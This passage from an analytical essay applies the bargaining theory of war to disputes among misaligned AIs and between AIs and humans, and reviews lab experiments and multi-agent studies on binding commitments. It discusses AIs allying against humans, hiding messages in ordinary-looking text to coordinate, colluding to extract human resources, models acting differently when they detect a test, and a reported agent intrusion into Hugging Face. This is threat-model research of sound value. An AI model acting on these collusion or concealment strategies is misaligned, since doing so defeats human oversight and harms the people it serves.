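Once humans can no longer recover anything, the loss from fighting falls back to 20 percent and the earlier dangers return. A and B may also have more to fight over. Suppose they have taken another 300 units from humans, so that 400 are now in dispute. If a fight would still destroy a fifth of the total, the bargaining range would be 80 units wide and the larger prize wouldn't make a deal harder. But if a fight would still destroy only 20 units, the loss would be just 5 percent, and a rise of slightly more than 0.05 in A's chance of winning could provoke B.

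One partner may also have gained more than the other. Suppose the loss is still 20 percent, but A can put the captured machines to use faster, so its chance of beating B will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. This is the earlier example of a preventive attack with four times as much at stake, and B would attack its former partner if it were patient enough.

There is some evidence of this pattern among states. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* finds that wars between former coalition partners are more likely when power shifts within the coalition, unless the side they defeated remains a strong common enemy. B could foresee such a war with A and try to leave humans strong enough to threaten A, or demand guarantees before helping A against them.

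### Disputes among three or more AIs

With three parties, there may be no peaceful outcome that all of them prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, models three states that know everything relevant and can make perfectly binding deals. Although two such states could always find an agreement, three sometimes can't if they have to settle on one policy that affects them all.

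For example, suppose three equally strong AIs share a network and must choose one security level between 0 and 100. They want 0, 50 and 100 respectively, and each judges an outcome by its distance from the level it wants. The winner of a fight sets the level, and each participant loses the equivalent of 10 points by fighting. If the AI that wants 0 attacked the one that wants 50, the level would be equally likely to end up at 0 or 50. Its average distance would be 25, plus 10 for the fight, so it prefers attacking to any level above 35. By the same reasoning, the AI that wants 100 prefers attacking the one that wants 50 to any level below 65. Whatever level they choose, at least one of the AIs would rather attack.

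The prospect of a wider war could still prevent fighting. In this example, the AI that wants 100 would join the fight rather than stay out, and the AI that wants 0 would rather accept 50 than fight both of the others. But Gallop finds other cases in which the third party stays out of a war, and some in which all three fight. He reports that disputes involving more than two states have escalated to war about 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disputes between two. The extra parties may not cause the escalation, since serious disputes are more likely to draw in other states.

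Gallop finds that parties who only want to divide a resource always have a split they all prefer to war. Processor time is therefore less of a problem than a shared network's security rules or a decision about whether any AI may build a more powerful successor.

Gallop's main model leaves out formal alliances, but alliances could upset even the division of a resource. Suppose three AIs each hold a third of the 100 units, and any two are certain to beat the third in a fight that destroys 20 units. Two allies could split the remaining 80 units and get 40 each instead of 33. They would lose by attacking only if the fight destroyed more than a third of the total. But the AI they planned to attack could offer one of them 45 units to change sides, and the abandoned partner could then make a better offer. This bidding could go on indefinitely, so an alliance lasts only if its members can bind themselves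 to it.

### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

Some people hope to control AIs by using the rivalry between them. AIs that are misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so humans could have them supervise one another and reward them for reporting plots. Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that the AIs would instead side with each other, even without mutual loyalty, because they could negotiate among themselves much faster and more precisely than with humans.

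The AIs might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, inspect each other's code, or plan to merge into a shared successor. Ruthenis also thinks that very good reasoners would come to reason alike, so each could predict what the others would agree to without exchanging messages. He finds these possibilities plausible, but thinks his conclusion requires only that the AIs can negotiate with each other more often than humans can negotiate with them.

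He compares humans to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is tempting, but the two nations meet each other many times before the next meeting with the tribe. One hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation. The other works out what is happening and makes a counter-offer that the tribe can't match. The two nations end up cooperating at the tribe's expense.

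A commenter on the post replied that real colonial powers fought each other, and native peoples chose sides among them. The commenter thinks this choice of allies helps explain why the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often playing both sides had left colonised people better off. The commenter accepted that it generally hadn't, but said outcomes still varied a great deal.

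The same commenter expects AIs to form two coalitions. AIs that partly share human values would ally with humanity because those values are the most obvious thing they have in common. The others would ally in response, but only out of necessity, and would probably turn on each other if they won.

Even the friendlier coalition might do little for humans. In Mohseni's model, if several AIs care somewhat about humans, each would rather another AI provided for them. An AI gives humans resources only if every AI that cares more about them has already given everything it has.

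Another commenter doubted that AIs would get the chance to conspire, because developers can run an AI as a service that forgets each request after handling it. This would make alliances much harder, but agents that work on long tasks and keep notes don't run this way.

#### What humans could offer

The bargaining theory supports only part of Ruthenis's argument. Suppose humans hold 100 units. A and B together would have a 90% chance of taking them, but neither could succeed alone, and the attack would destroy 20 units whether or not it succeeded. The two AIs would expect to gain 72 units, or about 43 for A and 29 for B if they split them 60–40. Humans would expect to keep only 8, so they would be willing to give B up to 92 units to refuse. A could offer B at most the 72 units the alliance expected to gain. Because the attack destroys resources, the allies would gain less than humans would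 lose.

But humans would have to learn about the plot in time, and B would have to trust them to deliver what they promised after the danger had passed. Even if humans promised B 50 units, B would side with A if it thought they were less than about 58 percent likely to deliver. Ruthenis's point about communication matters most here, because A and B may be able to verify each other's promises, while humans can't make equally believable ones.

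The alliance is also a deal, so it can fail for the same reasons as any other deal between A and B. A might suspect that B has already warned the humans. Each might hold back its best weapons and let the other take the losses. B would have to worry about how A would use its share of the winnings. AIs that can't make binding promises may therefore find it hard both to ally against humans and to keep the peace with each other. If they learn to make such promises, both should become easier.

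Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different architectures, so that they think differently and have trouble coordinating against humans. But these differences could also make it harder for two AIs to judge each other's strength or understand each other's commitments, which would increase the risk of war between them.

### War between AIs and humans

Goldstein limits his analysis of war between AIs and humans to AIs with roughly human-level power. If one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and he thinks the bargaining theory applies no more than it does to people stepping on ant-hills. When the two sides have roughly equal power, he considers war relatively likely, and some of his reasons also apply to war between two AIs.

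He expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to an AI's chances in a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently. Some people might be so sure that AIs are only tools that they would see nothing to bargain about. Two AIs could disagree for most of the same reasons, but they would be less likely to dismiss each other as tools.

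Goldstein also expects power to shift towards AIs as they gain computing power and data, make sudden jumps in ability and help improve themselves. This gives humans a reason to attack early. The problem could be milder between two AIs that grow at similar rates, unless one has a breakthrough.

Goldstein's remaining concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to recognise them, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

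Focal points often depend on the two sides having similar things to protect. A state may spare its enemy's civilians so that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein mentions that in 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested publishing "price lists" of what each attack would bring in return. For each of their cities, humans could name a computing cluster they would attack if that city were attacked.

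Two AIs would have more in common, so each could leave the other's backups or power supplies alone in return for the same treatment. But these limits would protect what the AIs value. Neither AI would have human cities of its own, so it would have no such reason to spare anyone else's. The AIs could therefore fight a war that they considered limited and still devastate the people living around their data centres.

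### Could humans escape to a rival AI?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful that competition between AIs could protect humans. He models AIs that place no value on human welfare and are too powerful for any government to punish. Each AI can take whatever humans produce in its own area but can't take from areas its rivals control. If an AI takes everything, humans permanently move part of their production to the area of a rival that takes less. The AI may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

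Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period once humans have left, and T what it gets per period by skimming. With a discount factor δ, it skims if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. For example, if S is 100 units, s is 20 and T is 50, the AI skims when its discount factor is at least 0.625.

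The argument depends on humans being able to leave. They might cross a border, but they couldn't take their farmland, mines or power stations with them. An AI that no government could punish might be able to stop them from leaving. The argument also depends on the rival taking less than the AI they leave, which Thompson assumes.

Thompson acknowledges that humans may have no exit if they can't flee, if the AIs collude or if one AI is far stronger than the rest. Collusion is a particular concern because AIs that are good at keeping the peace should also be good at colluding. A deal that divided computing capacity between A and B could also fix how much each takes from humans and require each to return anyone who flees. Without such a deal, competition for people could cause a fight, because workers who moved from A to B would strengthen B.

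Thompson argues that even if humans can't leave, a patient AI would take only part of what they produce, so that they have a reason to keep producing. If an AI had only one chance to take from them, they could produce just enough to live on unless it paid in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and humans who can neither punish it nor leave.

These protections weaken if the AI can replace human workers. Suppose that after taking everything, it could use machines to get 45 units per period from the same area. It would then keep skimming only if its discount factor were at least 0.91. If the machines could produce 50 units, no amount of patience would protect the humans. Thompson thinks an AI that didn't need human output would have little reason to steal, although it could still do great harm as a side effect, and humans might pay it to avoid that harm. But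 an AI with no use for what people make may still want the land and electricity they use.

### Is peace between AIs good for humans?

A deal only has to beat what each side would have if the talks failed, so Mohseni's result means that peace can leave the weaker party worse off than if it had never dealt with the stronger one. Suppose humans had 100 units of resources before AI and would keep 30 after a conflict. They would accept a deal that gave them 35, which would avoid war and waste nothing but leave them much poorer than before. AIs could put humans in this position without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

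In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them at least as well off as before only if they have enough leverage. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that depends on them plus the share they could make it lose if bargaining failed. Suppose humans need 30 percent of all resources to be as well off as before, and the AI could produce 80 percent as much without their help. The AI would give up at most 20 percent of the resources for their help. If humans could also make it lose 15 percent of its potential output, it would give up as much as 35 percent, and they could get the 30 percent they need.

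In this model, AIs that bid against each other for human help raise the human share only up to the value of that help, which is 20 percent. Copies of one AI might bargain as a single party instead of competing. If an AI can buy the same labour or chips from several groups of people, those groups can undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal.

Mohseni assumes that AIs will depend less on humans as they grow more capable, so this leverage would shrink. He accepts that humans would lose nothing if an AI neither needed them nor wanted anything they had. But the reasons to expect misaligned AIs to compete with each other are also reasons to expect them to want what humans have.

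Humans could therefore be worse off if A and B make peace than if they fight. In this section's opening example, humans recover 30 units if the two AIs fight and nothing if they reach a deal. Peace is better for humans only if the fight would do them more than 30 units of harm. A war that wrecked power stations could easily do that much, but a short exchange of cyberattacks confined to data centres might not.

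Better ways for AIs to inspect each other and make binding promises could prevent a destructive war, but they could also help AIs form a lasting alliance against humans. The effect on humans would therefore depend partly on whether they could use these methods too, and how early. Mohseni recommends developing ways to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still halt the transition to more independent AIs. If humans wait, the AIs will have more bargaining power when the two sides set terms.

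## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

No experiment has observed a large-scale dispute over resources between misaligned AIs, so nobody has direct evidence of how often A and B would fight. Indirect evidence can show whether the obstacles described earlier affect behaviour. In a laboratory game, researchers can remove one obstacle, such as the inability to make binding promises, and see whether people fight less. Real wars have much higher stakes, but many causes operate at once. Games between AI agents test whether software can learn to make deals, usually in settings far simpler than a dispute over data centres.

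### A laboratory test of two of Fearon's explanations

Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) used a single game to test both private information and the commitment problem. He first described the experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013). Seventy Harvard students played the game for money in 2011. Each acted as the leader of a country bargaining with an anonymous opponent over a prize of 10 points.

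The game has two stages:

1. Country A demands a share of the prize, and Country B agrees or fights. The two are equally strong, so in a war each would seize 5 points and lose 2 in costs, which leaves 3.
2. If B agreed, A becomes stronger and states its final demand. B again agrees or fights. A war would now leave A with 5 points and B with 1.

In some rounds A's first demand was binding, and in others A could change it at the second stage. Quek also varied what the players knew. Half knew their opponent's cost of war, while the others knew only their own and believed that their opponent's was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points.

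If A's demand is binding and both know the costs, A should demand 7 points. That leaves B with 3, the same as it would get from fighting, so the model predicts no war. If A can change its demand, B should foresee that A will demand 9 points once it is stronger and leave B with 1. B can get 3 by fighting immediately, so the model predicts that B will always fight.

| Condition | What the model predicts | Share of games that ended in war |
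|---|---|---|
| Costs known, demand binding | No war | 17% |
| Costs private, demand binding | Some risk of war | 23% |
| Costs known, demand can change | War every time | 63% |
| Costs private, demand can change | War every time | 55% |

Overall, 59 percent of games ended in war when A could change its demand, compared with 20 percent when it couldn't. Each student played five rounds under each rule, with the order reversed for half the students. The difference appeared in all three sessions. It was also statistically significant in the first five rounds alone, before anyone had switched rules.

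This is good evidence that commitment problems can cause fights, even when war destroys 4 of the 10 points at stake. In the earlier analysis of preventive attacks, a loss that large was enough to keep the peace if the declining side expected good terms later. In Quek's game, B can't expect good terms because A, the rising side, makes the final demand. If B had made the final offer, it could have kept 5 points and would have had no reason to fight for 3. The players also divide the prize only once, so A can't compensate B in advance, as a rising AI could by giving up most of today's capacity. Both features make preventive war more likely than in many real disputes.

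### Why fighting did not disappear

Players still fought in 17 percent of games when they knew each other's costs and A's demand was binding. Some students may have resented an unequal split and fought because rejecting it cost them little or nothing. B lost nothing by fighting if A demanded 7 points, and one point if A demanded 6. A point was worth 50 cents, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. Quek described the game as a war partly to discourage players from caring about each other's payoffs, but this may not have worked on everyone. Some players may also have made mistakes, since they had no practice rounds.

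Players were also more peaceful than the model predicts when A could change its demand. When the costs were known, 37 percent of those games ended without a war. Some students may have trusted their opponents, and some may have kept their word when they could have gained by breaking it.

Two AIs might follow their incentives more consistently than the students did. If so, they would fight less often than the students when promises were binding and more often when promises weren't. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often AIs would fight, but binding promises could reduce fighting even more among AIs than among students.

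### A weak test of private information

Private information made no significant difference to how often the students fought, but the experiment's design gave it little chance to have an effect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that hidden strength is less dangerous than the theory implies.

In the rounds with a binding demand, A doesn't know B's cost of war and does best by demanding either 6 or 7 points. To A, a demand of 6 appears to carry a 20 percent risk of war, and a demand of 7 a 40 percent risk, because B would fight if its cost were low enough. Both demands are worth 5.4 points to A on average. But Quek wanted to vary only the players' beliefs, so he gave every player a cost of 2. A player with that cost does at least as well by accepting either demand as by fighting. If everyone had played exactly according to the model, B would never have fought, even though A's demands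 would have seemed to A to risk war.

In the other rounds, the model predicts war whether or not the players know each other's costs, so private information couldn't make war more likely. Neither comparison resembles the earlier example, in which B makes a low offer and A has a one-in-three chance of being strong. A better test would give some players low costs and others high costs. Quek also notes that he tested only uncertainty about costs that were not catastrophic. His players had no doubts about who would gain more from a war, but two AIs might disagree about that.

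In ten further experiments, Quek tested other ways to enforce deals and send believable signals. Every form of enforcement reduced the risk of conflict. The results for signals were mixed. When players had to pay to make a threat, senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but receivers did not. An AI that gave up a lot to signal its strength might therefore fail to convince its rival, particularly if the rival had learned to bargain from human examples.

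Quek also describes an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas in which fighting could bring extra payoffs in later periods. Players fought more often when the game was more likely to continue. This fits the earlier argument that patient AIs have more to gain from a fight that settles a dispute for good. Whether a longer shared future encourages cooperation, as people often expect, depends on how a fight would affect later payoffs.

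### Evidence from real wars

Comparing the two explanations using real wars is much harder. Quek leaves private information out of his historical tests, because states always have some and researchers can't know everything each government was hiding. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if uncertainty causes wars, the states involved can't tell in advance whether a crisis will end in one. Researchers could then separate the crises that led to war from those that didn't only by knowing more than the participants did. States are uncertain about each other in peacetime too, so finding uncertainty before a war does little to explain the war.

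Shifts in power are easier to observe. Quek studied how leaders decided to act in three wars, then compared all the international wars in East Asia during the twentieth century. He concludes that, on balance, the evidence supports the commitment problem as an explanation for war. One of his cases is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders had come to believe their country would decline unless it expanded, which gave them a reason to fight while they still could.

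The length of a war can also be a clue to its cause. If two sides fight because they disagree about their relative strength, the fighting should gradually resolve the disagreement and let them settle. But if one side fights because it expects to decline, a few battles won't make its rival's promises any more believable. Wars caused by commitment problems should therefore be harder to end.

Wars between states since the Napoleonic era broadly fit this pattern. Those that followed a large change in relative power tended to last longer, kill more soldiers and use up more of the countries' income. After allowing for other influences, such as terrain and the number of countries involved, a typical war lasted less than two months if power had barely changed beforehand and about half a year if it had changed a great deal. Among wars without signs of a commitment problem, those with heavier fighting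 tended to be settled sooner, as we would expect if battles reveal information.

This evidence has clear weaknesses. A past change in power is only a rough sign that leaders feared a future one. Britain fought the Crimean War partly because it feared that Russia was about to take Constantinople, a fear that past changes in power would not reveal. The pattern is statistically reliable only after adjusting for those other influences. Both this comparison and Quek's include only wars that happened, so they can't show how often power shifts without war.

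If the pattern held for AIs, A and B might quickly end a fight that began because B underestimated A. A fight that B started to prevent A's rise would be harder to end, because B would have reason to keep fighting until A was too weak to rise. But the AIs might not get to learn from a series of battles if the first attack could disable one of them.

A preventive attack can also change what the victim believes about the attacker. After Pearl Harbor, Americans concluded that negotiating with Japan was pointless, because they saw the attack as a sign that Japan was aggressive by nature rather than afraid of decline. A state that reaches this conclusion may accept only unconditional surrender. A could make the same mistake about B, but might avoid it if it could inspect B's goals and confirm that B would have kept the peace if A's promises had been binding.

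### AI agents that learn to make deals

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tested whether AI agents can learn to use binding promises when each cares only about its own reward. The agents learned by trial and error, gradually favouring choices that brought them more reward. Every round of their games works like this:

1. Each agent proposes what it will do.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
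3. If every agent commits, the game carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

The researchers first used the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging the results over ten training runs. Binding promises made a large difference, as in Quek's experiment. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, the same agents learned to defect almost every time. Agents trained separately without this procedure also ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

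Another game resembles a dispute over territory. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of squares. For every square an agent has advanced, it gains 1 point per turn and its rival loses 2. Each agent does better by advancing no matter what the other does, but both lose points if both advance. Agents that could commit learned to stay at their starting squares, while agents trained by the other methods didn't learn to cooperate.

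The researchers then tried a game in which no single-round deal could benefit both agents. If one agent gives way, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. If neither gives way, both get nothing. Once the agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they learned to alternate, so each gained 1 point every two rounds. Fearon suggested that states could take turns with something they can't divide. This game shows why the promise has to cover both turns, because the agent that gives way first needs to know that the other will give way next.

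The method also worked with more participants. In a game where up to ten agents could contribute to a shared fund, they accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals. The agents also did not become easy to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected.

These results depend heavily on the game enforcing every deal. Agents didn't have to check whether others would keep their promises, and none could grow strong enough to break its own. They could all see the full state of the game, so none could hide its forces. The study therefore tests whether selfish agents would use a reliable way of making promises if they had one, but not whether two misaligned AIs could build one themselves.

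The procedure also avoids the commitment races described earlier, because no agent can bind itself unless all the others agree. A good deal is fairly obvious in these games, since the agents are in similar positions and can cooperate or take turns. A and B, however, would have to choose among many acceptable divisions.

Training may also have made agreement easier than it would be between real rivals. One version of the method penalises an agent for proposals that would leave *any* participant worse off than acting independently. Competing developers might have no reason to train their AIs this way. Another version lets the agents use each other's decision rules during training. When each agent had to estimate the other's rules instead, they still learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although less steadily at first, which is more encouraging for AIs that can't read each other's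 code.

But all these agents had many chances to practise. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a lot of new experience, because it doesn't reuse data from earlier rounds. Two AIs that could destroy each other's data centres couldn't learn by repeatedly fighting and starting again. They would have to apply lessons from other disputes or reason their way to a deal the first time.

### Interpreting tests with language models

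Language models can negotiate in ordinary words, which lets researchers place them in more realistic disputes, such as a simulated international crisis. But the models learn from large amounts of text, including many histories and novels in which a crisis leads to war. A model that attacks in a simulation might be imitating those accounts rather than responding to what it could gain or lose by attacking.

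Researchers could test this by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the description. If a model fights over "territory" but divides "processor time" peacefully, the words are influencing its behaviour. Experiments with people raise a similar question. Quek says experimenters disagree about whether to present such games as real situations or in abstract terms.

Changing the payoffs would be even more informative. In the earlier example with a strong or weak A, B should risk a fight if fighting would destroy a fifth of the capacity, but make the safe offer if fighting would destroy half. A model that only imitated stories about war would have little reason to switch. However, a model that had read about the bargaining theory might give the textbook answer in the test and still behave differently in a dispute over something it wanted.

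Experimenters usually give the model its goal. A prompt might tell it to gain as much computing capacity as possible, which is a goal that a misaligned AI is supposed to develop without instruction. The test can then show how well the model pursues an assigned goal, but not whether it would seek resources for its own purposes. The model also loses nothing it values when a simulated fight destroys 20 imaginary units, unless it has come to value its score.

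A different problem with tests between copies of one model is that they could make agreement look easier or harder than it would be between AIs from different developers. If both copies thought it fair to share the savings from peace equally, they would agree on 58–42 immediately, while AIs from different developers might not agree so quickly. But copies that reason in the same way might also both decide to insist on better terms, which would make agreement harder.

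In July 2026, many agents from a single developer coordinated during the intrusion into Hugging Face described earlier. This is weak evidence about how agents with opposed goals would behave, because the agents in the intrusion had no apparent dispute with each other.

The simulated purchase and the cybersecurity contest described earlier each tested part of the problem. But the buyer and seller couldn't settle their dispute by force, and the agents in the contest weren't choosing between an attack and an agreed division. A direct test would have to let agents either attack or agree on a division.

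Quek's design would be a good starting point. Researchers could train models from different developers to pursue different goals that all required computing capacity, then have them bargain over that capacity. In one version, A's chance of winning would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and A could promise B 40 units in every later period. If B attacked much less often when the promise was binding, this would be evidence that commitment problems affect AIs as well as people. The researchers could then keep the promise binding but hide A's strength from B, this time including some versions of A that really were strong. The models might still recognise that they were being tested and behave more peacefully than they would with real data centres at stake.
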